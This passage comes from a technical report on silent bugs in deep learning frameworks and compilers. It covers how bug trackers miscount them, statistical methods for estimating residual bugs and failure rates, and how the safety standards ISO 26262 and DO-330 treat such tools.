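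Keyword searches can also miss bugs. A change titled "Use 32-bit total in norm" could fix a wrong result without matching Chen and colleagues' search terms. Tambon and colleagues acknowledge that the open issues they excluded might contain silent bugs.

### How much the silent share could change

Chen and colleagues' sample has 243 bugs with incorrect functionality and 514 crashes, so the first group makes up 32% of the two combined. Suppose that a silent bug is k times less likely than a crash to reach the sample. The corrected share is then

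243k / (243k + 514)

Nobody has measured k, so the values below are assumptions. The last column repeats the calculation with the 206 bugs that remain after excluding those that involve wrong model structures or wrong or needless error messages.

| Assumed k | Silent share, all 243 bugs | Silent share, 206 bugs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19% | 17% |
| 1 (no bias) | 32% | 29% |
| 2 | 49% | 44% |
| 5 | 70% | 67% |
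| 10 | 83% | 80% |
| 20 | 90% | 89% |

Silent bugs become the majority once k exceeds about 2.1. A moderate bias at each step would be enough, because the losses multiply. If a silent bug were half as likely as a crash to get through each of three steps, k would be 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. By comparison, the broad definition of incorrect functionality makes little difference, at most five percentage points in the table.

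Two earlier results give a rough idea of k for the steps that involve users. Wrong output accounted for about 12% of the bugs in Du and colleagues' user reports on TVM, Glow and nGraph, but 25% in Shen and colleagues' fixes for the same compilers. In the reports there were 12 wrong-output bugs for every 88 others, and in the fixes 25 for every 75, so

k ≈ (25 / 75) / (12 / 88) ≈ 2.4

The two teams used different labels, which could account for part of the gap. This value can't go into the table as is, because Chen and colleagues already worked from fixes, and the value leaves out bugs that neither users nor developers found.

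There are reasons to doubt that k is very large. In four of the fuzzing studies that looked for both kinds of bug, 24% to 55% of the bugs found were silent, although fuzzers also detect crashes more easily. Once somebody recognizes a wrong result, developers seem to take it seriously, judging by the priority labels for torch.compile. In the Keras sample, wrong calculations, parameter settings and saved models had the shortest median times to a fix, while wrong shapes and displayed messages had the longest. k could even be below 1 at the fixing step.

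A single value of k is also a simplification, because one report is enough to put a bug in the tracker. Suppose that each affected user has a 1% chance of reporting a crash and a 0.1% chance of reporting a silent bug, independently of the others:

| Affected users | Chance that somebody reports the crash | Chance that somebody reports the silent bug | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 9.6 |
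| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 63% | 1.6 |

The undercount is therefore likely to be small for operations that almost everyone uses and large for bugs that appear only with an unusual shape, format or GPU, as many cuBLAS bugs do.

Even a reliable value of k would not give the number of missing bugs. If every crash reached the sample, k = 10 would imply 2,430 silent bugs in the software and period studied. If only half of the crashes did, it would imply 4,860, although the silent share would still be 83%.

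### Reports that turn out not to be bugs

Trackers also overcount bugs, because some reports are mistaken. In *False-Positive Bug Reports in Deep Learning Compilers*, Huang, Shen and colleagues studied five years of closed issues and forum threads about TVM and Intel's compiler OpenVINO. Of the 1,075 cases they could classify, 448 (42%) were not compiler bugs. The share was 35% for TVM and 52% for OpenVINO, and it varied little from year to year.

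| Cause | False reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectly configured software or hardware | 154 | 34% |
| Incorrect use of the compiler | 133 | 30% |
| Misunderstood features or limitations | 102 | 23% |
| Invalid model or input | 51 | 11% |
| Typing mistakes | 8 | 2% |

In one false report that looked just like a silent bug, a user ran a compiled TVM program twice on the same input and got different results. The program allocated memory for a tensor and returned it without writing anything to it. TVM's developers replied that users shouldn't expect uninitialized memory to hold the same values each time. Other users mistook an ordinary loss of precision for a bug.

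However, the 42% false alarm rate covers more than reports of wrong results. Nearly half of the 448 false reports arose while users were installing the compiler or while it was transforming a model, and many of these involved an error message. Only about 75 concerned running the compiled model, the stage that includes inconsistent results. Huang and colleagues do not give a separate false alarm rate for that stage.

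The 42% also leaves out the unclear cases. The study excluded about 2,970 of its 4,044 candidate issues and threads, mainly because the discussion was too limited or had no clear resolution. Depending on what those were, false reports could make up from 11% to 84% of the candidates. Many of the excluded threads were probably ordinary questions, but some may have been real wrong results that nobody could explain.

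Huang and colleagues followed the maintainers' judgment about what counts as a bug, which varies between projects. Some projects treat an internal compiler error caused by a missing option as the user's fault, while others treat it as a bug in error handling.

False reports distort raw counts most. In the torch.compile study, 253 of 1,582 reports (16.0%) described wrong output, but developers confirmed only 160 of them, including duplicates. If every report with another symptom was genuine, silent bugs account for 160 of 1,489 genuine reports, or 10.7%. If developers would have rejected the other reports at the same rate, the share stays at 16.0%. Samples of merged fixes, such as Chen and colleagues', have much less of this problem because a developer thought each bug was worth fixing.

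Sorting out false reports takes work. In TVM, the median false report stayed open for 91 hours, compared with 101 for the median real bug. Huang and colleagues tested whether the language model GPT-4o could help, and their best prompt found 42% of the false reports. But 14% of the reports it flagged were real bugs, about 30 of the 627 in the data. A newer model would probably do better, but closing flagged reports automatically would be another way for real bugs to go uncounted.

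### Which figures the trackers can support

Issue trackers are good evidence of how bugs arise, even if many bugs go unreported. When developers confirm a bug and the fix identifies its cause, the issue shows that this kind of mistake can occur in released software. For example, a few confirmed bugs caused by in-place changes to shared memory are enough to justify a test for such changes.

Counts of separate, confirmed bugs can also serve as lower bounds. Li and colleagues' sample supports a minimum of 115 wrong-result bugs reported in torch.compile over two years, excluding one that was not a torch.compile bug. Developers have closed those reports, so the minimum applies to past bugs, not to those in the current release.

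The same records are not enough to estimate the proportion of all bugs that are silent, because the estimate depends so heavily on k. They are also not enough to estimate the chance that a particular training run is wrong, because trackers do not record how many runs were correct.

Recorded bug counts also may not show which framework has more bugs. Chen and colleagues found 79 bugs with incorrect functionality in PyTorch and 43 in TensorFlow. If each framework had 200 such bugs, and people found and fixed 40% of them in one and 20% in the other, the counts would be similar, at 80 and 40. The framework with more recorded bugs would then have had more attentive users and developers. A rise in reports over time is just as hard to interpret, because a new testing tool can add dozens in a few months even if the quality of the code hasn't changed.

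A lack of bug reports is weak evidence that an operation is correct, especially if few people use it or check its output. A team can search the tracker for known bugs before adopting an operation, but it still has to test the operation with its own shapes, number formats and hardware.

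## Estimating how many silent bugs remain

Issue trackers don't list every bug, so people have to estimate what is left in a tool. They may estimate the number of residual bugs, which are those still present in a release after developers have fixed all the known ones, or the probability that a given use triggers one. Safety depends on this probability. Suppose framework A contains 1,000 silent bugs that each spoil one prediction in 10 billion, while framework B contains a single bug that spoils one in 10,000. B has fewer bugs but gives wrong predictions about 1,000 times as often.

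*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Someone with one computer could ignore such a fault, but a company running 10,000 copies of the system would encounter it about twice a year.

### Capture-recapture

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and fishing again. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) lists software faults among the other uses of this method. Suppose a fuzzer finds 40 bugs in one version of a compiler, and reviewers who read the code find 30, of which six are also on the fuzzer's list. The reviewers therefore found 6/40, or 15%, of the fuzzer's bugs. If they found 15% of all the bugs, the total is

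30 / 0.15 = 40 × 30 / 6 = 200

Together they found 64 different bugs, so about 136 remain. The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. With four shared bugs the estimated total would be 300, and with eight it would be 150.

The formula assumes that all bugs are equally easy to find. Here is an example in which they are not:

| | Bugs in the compiler | Fuzzer finds | Reviewers find | Both find, on average |
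|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 20 | 15 | 6 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 20 | 15 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1,050 | 40 | 30 | 6.3 |

The formula now gives 40 × 30 / 6.3, or about 190, although the compiler has 1,050 bugs. Nearly all the overlap comes from the easy bugs, so the reviewers seem to have found a much larger share of the total than they did. A bug that neither method can find, such as one that occurs only on a GPU nobody tested, has no effect on the estimate.

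Li and colleagues' benchmark of 77 known torch.compile bugs makes it possible to check the method against a known total. The five fuzzers they ran detected 12, 12, 6, 4 and 4 of the bugs, which came to 26 different ones. If the fuzzers worked independently and all N bugs were equally easy to find, the expected number of different bugs would be

N × [1 − (1 − 12/N)² × (1 − 6/N) × (1 − 4/N)²]

This equals 26 when N is about 38. The true total was 77, so capture-recapture would have missed about half of the bugs, including many that the fuzzers had almost no chance of finding.

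The estimate can also be too high. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that the method needs the number of defects each inspector found alone and the number both found, and that it treats the inspectors' detections as independent. If a fuzzer tests mostly kernels and the reviewers read mostly Python code, they will find few of the same bugs even when few remain, and this small overlap raises the estimate.

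More elaborate versions allow bugs to differ in how hard they are to find and testers to differ in skill. In an example from *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018), six samples of test reports contained 12 different bugs, seven of which appeared in only one sample, and the model predicted a total of 24. These versions need more data. According to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014), a usable estimate requires at least four inspectors.

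Published fuzzing results seldom contain the data needed for this estimate. Researchers mostly report new bugs and leave out rediscoveries, and the fuzzer Reprise is designed to avoid known bugs. This saves the developers' time but removes the overlap that the estimate depends on. *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) suggests using all the bugs that a group of fuzzers found as a stand-in for the true total. That is reasonable for ranking the fuzzers, because the error is the same for each of them, but it can't show how many bugs they all missed.

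### Reliability growth models

Reliability growth models use the dates of discoveries. As developers fix bugs, new ones usually turn up more slowly, and the model extends this trend into the future. One of the oldest, the Goel–Okumoto model, predicts that people will have found

a × (1 − e^(−bt))

bugs by time t, where a is the total number of bugs and b determines how fast the discoveries slow down. If people find 100 bugs in the first year and 50 in the second, the yearly number is halving. The total is then 200, and 50 remain.

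The Musa–Okumoto model uses the formula α × ln(βt + 1) instead, which has no upper limit. With α = 104 and β = 1.62, it fits the same two years equally well:

| End of year | Bugs found, Goel–Okumoto | Bugs found, Musa–Okumoto |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 150 | 150 |
| 3 | 175 | 184 |
| 10 | 200 | 295 |

One model predicts that 50 bugs remain at the end of year 2, while the other predicts that discoveries will never end. Even after the third year, it would be hard to tell which model is right.

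In *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software*, Mičko, Chren and Rossi (2022) fitted nine such models to about 384,000 bug records from 88 projects. For eight of the nine, the average R² (the share of the variation that a model accounts for) was above 0.93. High values are easier to reach here because a running total of bugs can only rise, and all nine curves rise too. Mičko and colleagues warn that a model can fit well and predict badly, citing a study of five projects in which the Weibull model had the best fit and the worst predictions.

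The models also rest on the assumptions that developers fix each bug at once without creating another, that nobody adds code during testing, and that the amount of testing is the same every month. These assumptions suit a finished product better than a framework. PyTorch gets new features continually, and a burst of reports from a new fuzzer would show up in a model as a change in the software. Small bug counts are another obstacle. Mičko and colleagues got notably bad fits for releases with fewer than 20 issues, and NVIDIA's patch notes describe only 14 distinct wrong-result bugs in cuBLAS, spread over several releases.

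### Bugs that appear exactly once

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compares testing with a survey of insects in a rainforest. Each test is one captured insect, and its species is whatever the tester records about it, such as the bug it triggered. Ecologists estimate the chance that the next insect belongs to a new species with a formula by I. J. Good, who credited it to Alan Turing:

chance of a new species ≈ s / n

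Here s is the number of species seen exactly once, and n is the number of insects. This works because, if we shuffle the n insects, the last one is a new discovery only if no other insect belongs to its species. That is true of s of the n insects.

Suppose 9,950 of 10,000 tests pass and 50 fail. The failures come from 12 bugs, five of which appear only once. The chance that the next test reveals a new bug is about 5 / 10,000, or 0.05%. Dividing 5 by the 50 failures instead gives 10%, the chance that the next *failure* comes from a new bug. The s/n formula therefore gives a probability per use only if n includes successful uses.

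Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the formula to people who try out software before its release. They describe s/n as a conservative upper bound that never understates the risk, but this is true only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 50 encounters, the mean estimate was 8.1% and the true mean 7.7%, but the estimate was below the true value in 43% of the runs. A team that wants a reliable bound has to add a margin for sampling error, as the paper suggests.

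A fuzzer's s/n describes the inputs the fuzzer generates, which may be very different from users' inputs. Many fuzzers also choose new inputs based on earlier results, so their tests aren't a random sample. Böhme tried the method on six programs with one such fuzzer and found a reasonably low bias. However, *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites later work that found existing methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk with such fuzzers.

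If no test has failed, the tester can count something else, such as the paths that tests take through the program. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) presents s/n, the number of paths seen exactly once divided by the number of tests, as an upper bound on the chance that the next generated input exposes an error. Relying on this bound is risky for silent bugs. The estimate is zero if every path has appeared at least twice, but a path that has already been tested can still compute a wrong number from an untried value.

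Public bug trackers don't suit the formula because people rarely report a known bug again. Nearly every bug therefore appears once, and s/n is close to 1 however good the software is. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas recommend automatically recording how many users each defect affects. Software companies can do this for crashes, but a program can't send a record of a wrong result it doesn't detect.

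### The rule of three

A team can estimate the probability of a failure directly, without counting bugs. Suppose each use of a tool fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still plausible after n successes, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 30,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 3/30,000, or one in 10,000.

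The 95% means that a tool that fails more often than once in 10,000 uses would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 30,000 trials. It does not mean the tool has a 95% chance of failing no more often than that, because that chance also depends on how reliable the tool was likely to be before testing. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of 4,602 failure-free trials, which support a bound of one in 1,000 at that level. It also states that the oracle must be perfect and the trials must represent real use.

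Tests for silent bugs rarely meet the first condition. If the oracle notices only a fraction d of failures, the chance that a trial visibly fails is p × d. The rule of three then limits p × d to 3/n, so

p ≤ 3 / (n × d)

For 30,000 trials in which nobody noticed a failure, the results are:

| Share of failures noticed (d) | 95% upper bound on p | Possible wrong results per million uses |
|---|---|---|
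| 1 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| 0.338 | 0.0003 | 296 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 10,000 |

The 0.338 is the share of known torch.compile bugs that the five fuzzers detected. It is convenient for the arithmetic but unsuitable as d in a real calculation, because it weights every bug equally, whereas d depends on how many failures each bug causes. Suppose a tool has three bugs and the oracle recognizes the effects of one. Then d is 0.99 if that bug causes 99% of the failures, but 0.01 if it causes 1% of them. In the second case, the bound is 100 times weaker than with a perfect oracle.

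The 33.8% also reflects bugs that the fuzzers missed because they never ran an input that triggers them, whereas d measures only how often a test detects a failure that has occurred. A team could estimate d by planting faults in a copy of the tool, running realistic inputs and counting how many of the wrong results its test flags. This works only if the planted faults are about as hard to detect as real ones. d is zero for failures that the oracle cannot detect, such as those from a kernel that both sides of a differential test share, and no number of trials gives a bound for them.

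### Why testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates

Civil aviation requires some systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to test for a similar target, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. The mean time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, so a test of one copy of the system would take 1.1 million years on average to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would reduce that average to 114 years.

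Reliability growth models have the same problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as researchers removed bugs. They found that 23 bugs would have to be removed to reach the required level, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years, even if the trend continued perfectly.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion from another direction. They imagine an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a time t₀ without failing. In their model, the chance that it will run for a further time t is

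t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should therefore give even odds on another 1,000, and even odds on a billion more hours would require a billion hours without a failure first. Debugging also brings diminishing returns, because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one system's test data, the estimated mean time to failure rose by a factor of 3.6 while total testing time rose by a factor of 11.7.

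If a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, and the observer had no earlier opinion of the method, the chance that the next system succeeds is only 11/12. Writing two versions of a program independently helps less than one might hope, because the same difficult inputs tend to make both fail.

These arguments apply less strictly to software that can run many trials quickly. To support a bound of one failure in a billion uses, the rule of three requires 3 billion trials without a failure. A small kernel running 1,000 trials per second could complete them in 35 days. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing could be feasible for a system that receives one input a month, if each test takes a tenth of a second. They add that testers must also check each answer, which can take longer than running the program. Running 3 billion chatbot trials and reliably checking each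 answer would be far more expensive than testing a small kernel.

In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini write that cheaper computing has made very long tests more practical. The main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment and the oracle can be trusted, rather than whether enough trials were run. Littlewood and Strigini also object to being cited for a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

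### Conservative Bayesian inference

Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant observer knows only the test results. An engineer usually knows more, for instance that experts have reviewed the code, but may not be able to turn this knowledge into a complete set of probabilities. Bishop and colleagues therefore ask for only one statement, such as "I am 99% confident that the failure probability is below 0.0005," and work out the worst result consistent with it.

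Before any testing, the worst case puts the whole 99% exactly at 0.0005 and assumes that in the other 1% the software always fails:

0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0105

One success shows that the software doesn't always fail, and 50 successes make most high failure rates unlikely. After 50 failure-free trials, the worst-case probability that the next trial fails is 0.00057. The rule of three gives 3/50, or 0.06, but the two figures mean different things.

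Most of that improvement comes from the engineer's original statement, so if the 99% was too optimistic, the result is too. The figure also never falls below 0.0005, however many successes follow, because the engineer has expressed no belief about lower values. It can approach zero if the engineer gives some probability to the software having no faults. That might be sensible for a short kernel with a proof of correctness, but not for the whole of PyTorch or cuBLAS.

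The worst case also depends on what the engineer wants to claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the lowest probability that software will handle the next m uses correctly. The most pessimistic beliefs for one use differ from those for a million, so an engineer can't get the result for a million uses by raising the result for one use to the millionth power.

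Conservative Bayesian inference answers part of the objection to testing, because it lets a modest number of trials support a stronger claim if other sources provide good evidence. Its basic form still assumes a perfect oracle, realistic inputs and independent trials.

### Versions, batches and real use

All these calculations assume that the software doesn't change. Suppose a team runs 10,000 failure-free trials on each of three releases. If a change between releases might matter, only the last 10,000 trials count, and the upper bound on the failure probability is three in 10,000 instead of one in 10,000. The same applies to a new compiler, CUDA library or type of GPU. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make software worse by any amount, so earlier successes give little assurance without evidence that the fix introduced no new fault.

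Trials on a GPU are often dependent. A program that sends 30,000 prompts through a model in batches of 32 runs only 938 batches, so for a bug that spoils a whole batch, the bound is 3/938, or about one in 313. If every batch also has the same shape and uses the same kernels, a bug that depends only on the shape will affect all of them or none, so the whole run counts as one trial for that bug.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, study how much doubts about the independence of tests matter. In their model, one failure can make another more likely. In the extreme case, every test has the same outcome as the first, so software with a failure probability of one in 10,000 passes any number of tests with probability 0.9999.

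They then consider an engineer who thinks there is a 5% chance that successive outcomes are positively correlated. As successes accumulate, the engineer's worst-case confidence in the software first rises, then falls towards zero. The fall makes sense because a very long run of successes can also mean that the tests are too easy or that the oracle is missing failures. Both explanations are plausible for silent bugs.

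The trials must also resemble real use, but the developers of a general framework don't know how all its users will combine shapes, formats and hardware. The softmax bug in cuDNN 8.3.0 seemed to occur only with a batch size of 1. A tester who chose 300 batch sizes at random from 1 to 127 would have had a 9% chance of never choosing 1. The rule of three would then have given an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, but a program that always used a batch size of 1 could have had wrong results far more often.

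### No published estimate for a framework or compiler

No published study appears to estimate how many silent bugs remain in any deep learning framework or compiler, or how likely a typical use is to trigger one. The figure of 38 calculated above is not an estimate for torch.compile, because it concerns a set of bugs that were all known.

Researchers could roughly estimate how many silent bugs remain by freezing one release, running several very different testing methods on it, and recording every bug each method finds, including known ones. The estimate would probably be too low because some bugs are hard to find.

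The probability is easier to estimate for one deployed model than for a whole framework. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case. A company that runs one model on a fixed framework version and one type of GPU could randomly sample real requests and recompute the results with separate, more precise code. This would largely solve the problem of unknown usage, as long as the requests don't change much afterwards. The company would still need to estimate d and repeat the check after an upgrade.

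## What a safety argument can claim about these tools

A company that recomputes a sample of real requests doesn't need to know how many bugs PyTorch contains, because its claim is narrower. Suppose a team trains a pedestrian detector in PyTorch and compiles it for a car. The team could claim that PyTorch and the compiler have no bugs that matter for this detector. It could claim only that this training run and compilation gave the intended result. Or it could claim that the car is safe even if the tools went wrong, for instance because a separate radar system also brakes for obstacles.

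| Claim | Evidence it needs | How far published evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is free of relevant bugs | A proof, or reliable tests of every relevant operation, shape, format and GPU | Hardly ever for a whole framework, sometimes for a small kernel |
| This run produced the intended result | Comparison of the run with an independent calculation | Often, for the inputs and conditions that the team compared |
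| The finished model is safe whatever happened in the tool | Tests of the exact deployed build, and safeguards that work when the model is wrong | Depends on the system, and bug records alone cannot settle it |

Limiting the first claim to relevant bugs is of limited help, because the team has to know in advance which conditions matter. A team that listed its operations, shapes and formats could still have overlooked the cuBLAS bugs that appeared only when the GPU was also running other work.

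A monitor that checks the model during operation is one kind of evidence for the third claim. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) presents one as a separate safety mechanism under the car industry's safety standard. A monitor can catch a bad output whether a compiler bug or poor training caused it, but only if the output looks wrong. For example, it can easily reject a detected pedestrian with a negative height, but a pedestrian missing from the output is much harder to detect.

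### How safety standards treat development tools

Part 8 of that standard, ISO 26262, covers software tools. Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues explain in their paper *ISO 26262* that the user first decides whether an error in the tool could put a fault into the product or hide one. If so, the user estimates how likely the rest of the development process is to prevent or detect the error. The answers give a tool confidence level from TCL1 to TCL3. The level indicates how much confidence in the tool is needed, not how much has been established, so TCL3 is the most demanding level and TCL1 requires no special evidence about the tool.

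ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2016), a guideline from the German electrical industry association, rates a tool that generates C code at TCL3 if nobody checks the code. The rating drops to TCL1 if the team fully verifies the code, runs a special checking tool on it, or compares it with the output of a second generator. Under the standard, a team can therefore check each result instead of making a claim about the tool.

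Extra checks can save a lot of the work of qualification, the formal process of showing that a tool is suitable for a particular use. Slotosch and colleagues analysed 37 tools in a car software project and found that 11 needed qualification. After the project added checks, such as inspecting a log of the compiler calls, only one still needed it.

Aviation has a separate document for qualifying tools, DO-330. In *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, Pothon (2013) explains that the requirements depend on how critical the aircraft's software is and on whether the tool could insert an error into it or only fail to detect one. According to the testing company Rapita Systems, a tool that produces part of the most critical software must be qualified at the strictest of five levels, unless somebody verifies its output. Pothon writes that qualifying a code generator takes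 about as much effort as developing the aircraft software. That may be realistic for a small generator, but hardly for a framework that continually gets new features.

Standards bodies wrote these rules mainly for tools that help people write code, but in deep learning a training program sets the weights. *Tool Qualification Aspects in ML-Based Airborne Systems Development* (Dmitriev, Kaakai and colleagues, 2023) proposes extending the aviation criteria to tools that train models or manage their data. For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) has a chapter on confidence in AI development frameworks and other tools. According to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), the equivalent aviation standard for machine learning was still a draft on October 2, 2026, with publication planned for December 31.

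### Who is responsible for a tool

*The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development* (Bagnara, 2021) emphasizes that a team can qualify a tool only for a specific use, and that final responsibility lies with the user, not the vendor. Validation must take place in the user's environment, with the exact configuration used in production. Tests of PyTorch on one type of GPU would therefore not qualify it for another.

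NVIDIA similarly places responsibility on its customers. In a notice attached to its cuBLAS patch notes, it states that it does not design, authorize or warrant its products for medical, military, aircraft, space or life support equipment, or for uses where a failure could reasonably be expected to cause injury, death, or damage to property or the environment. It says customers who use the products in these ways do so at their own risk. It also says that it does not necessarily test all parameters of each product, and that customers must do the testing their application needs.

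The notice is a legal disclaimer, so it is not evidence that cuBLAS is unreliable. But a team can't treat a cuBLAS release as NVIDIA's promise that it is suitable for a safety-critical system.

### Why a history without complaints is weak evidence

A common argument for trusting PyTorch or cuBLAS is that so many people already use them. ISO 26262 accepts a version of this argument, called increased confidence from use, but Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* explains that the earlier use must have had the same purpose and comparable use cases. Bagnara lists this method as recommended for a TCL3 tool in the two most safety-critical classes of car software, but lists validating the tool or developing it to a safety standard as highly recommended.

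Conrad, Munier and Rauch write in *Qualifying Software Tools According to ISO 26262* that the general industrial standard IEC 61508 gives more weight to past use. They add that the standard's second edition requires users to qualify each new version of a development tool but lets them reuse evidence from an earlier version.

Past use is much better evidence against crashes than against silent bugs. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that a compiler has a bug affecting a certain kind of model. If the bug causes crashes, there is a 90% chance that somebody would have complained by now. If it silently gives wrong results, the chance is only 10%. Nobody has complained, so the probability that the bug exists is now:

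crash: (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) = 9%

silent bug: (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) = 47%

From the clean history, the engineer can nearly rule out the crash but learns little about whether the silent bug exists. These percentages are invented, but several cuBLAS bugs remained in released versions for more than a year even though the library is widely used.

The requirement for comparable use cases is also hard to meet. Millions of correct multiplications on idle GPUs, or in large batches, are weak evidence that a multiplication will be correct on a busy GPU or in a batch of one.

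Pothon describes how an aviation team might use a tool's history to propose dropping some later checks, if the records show that those checks never found an error. This makes sense if the checks could have found the errors. With silent bugs, a check may have found nothing because it compared the wrong numbers or used too wide a tolerance. Before dropping a check, the team could try it on planted faults. The history is much stronger evidence if users regularly recomputed their results and recorded the outcome.

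### The argument that teams test the trained model anyway

The best reason to worry less about silent bugs in training is that teams test the resulting model before they deploy it. Many different sets of weights can work well, so a training run doesn't have to produce one correct set. If a wrong gradient makes the model worse, its test scores should be lower, and the team can reject the model without knowing the cause. If the model still performs well enough, the wrong gradient may not matter.

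Small errors in a prediction are often harmless. If a detector gives "pedestrian" a score of 4.1 and "lamp post" a score of 2.3, errors of 0.01 in both scores cannot change the answer. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) reports that every compiler in its consistency test changed the models' outputs slightly without changing their predictions. The argument resembles the ISO 26262 rule that fully verifying a tool's output can remove the need to qualify the tool.

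This is a good argument about many training bugs, but it depends on the test, which may use the same faulty software. Slotosch and colleagues point out that a test comparing outputs with reference values will probably reveal a compiler fault in the product, but that a fault in the compiled test program can let a bad product pass. A framework that miscalculates accuracy could also let a bad model pass. Sharing the software is less of a problem when the fault is in the model's own calculations, because the test then measures the same faulty outputs that users will get.

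A test set can also miss errors on rare inputs. If a bug makes one prediction in 100,000 wrong, a test set of 10,000 examples has a 90% chance of containing none of the affected inputs. Even if it contains one, the measured accuracy falls by at most 0.01 percentage points. A service that handles a million requests a day would still give about ten wrong answers daily because of the bug.

Measuring code coverage doesn't solve this. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) cites a finding that a single random input ran 100% of a neural network's code. Most networks perform the same operations on every input, and their behaviour depends on the weights.

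Compilation makes coverage even harder to judge. Bagnara gives the example of a short C function with a loop. Calling it with the number 1 runs every line of the source code. But the optimized version has a separate section that processes four loop steps at a time and runs only for numbers above 4, so the test never reaches it. A GPU kernel's special case for large matrices could go untested in the same way.

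Finally, the deployed build may differ from the one the team tested. *A Tale of Two DL Cities* (2024) reports 87 confirmed or fixed bugs in the code that loads models into the compilers TVM, TensorRT and OpenVINO. One involved PyTorch's Threshold operation, which keeps numbers above a chosen limit and replaces all others with a chosen value. The compiler treated it as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. With a limit of 1 and a replacement value of 0, an input of 0.5 should become 0, but ReLU leaves it at 0.5. The two operations agree when the limit and replacement value are both 0, so a test with those settings would pass.

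According to *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), the machine learning guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA and the company Daedalean recommends verifying the data, the learning process and the inference model separately. A model that runs in compiled form on an aircraft would then need more than high scores in PyTorch.

Final testing is strongest when the team tests the exact deployed build on the same type of hardware, under realistic load, and calculates the scores with separate software. Even then, it covers only the behaviour that the tests measure.

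### Checks that support a claim about one run

| Check | Bugs it can catch | Bugs it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A second, independent software stack | Framework, compiler and kernel faults in one of the stacks | Faults in shared libraries, or in weights and input data that both stacks use |
| Compiled against uncompiled outputs | Errors in graph capture, optimization and memory handling | Faulty kernels that both versions call |
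| Checks during training | Frozen weights, diverging copies and wrongly scaled gradients | Errors in a few tensor elements, and faults that a reference run shares |
| Fixed versions with a review of known bugs | Published bugs whose conditions the team can check | Undiscovered and undisclosed bugs |
| Formally verified components | Logical errors in the part that the proof covers | Faults in kernels, rounding or later compilation outside the proof |

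A second stack covers the most types of bug, but only if it is independent of the first. PyTorch and TensorFlow are separate frameworks, yet on an NVIDIA GPU both can call cuBLAS for the same multiplication. Slotosch and colleagues warn of the same problem in ordinary compilers, where two products may contain the same commercial parser.

Suppose each of two stacks gives a wrong result for 1% of inputs. If their faults are independent, both are wrong for about one input in 10,000, and their wrong results will often differ. But if half of each stack's errors come from a shared library, both are wrong for at least 50 inputs in 10,000. In those cases they may give the same wrong result, so comparing them won't reveal the error. Running the second calculation on a CPU with a different maths library avoids most of this overlap, although both calculations may still use the same damaged weights.

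Comparing compiled with uncompiled outputs takes less work, because the team already has both versions. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) notes that its tolerance for such comparisons is consistent with the one in TVM's own tests. Conrad and colleagues mention this kind of comparison, called back-to-back testing, as an option under IEC 61508 when there isn't enough evidence about the tool itself.

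Some errors, like those Ge and colleagues collected, appear only after earlier calls, so a single comparison can miss them. The team should call the compiled model repeatedly, change the weights and input sizes between calls, and compare the outputs each time.

Tools such as TrainCheck and *TTrace* check training while it runs, which comparisons of the finished model cannot do, but they don't show that the model is later compiled correctly.

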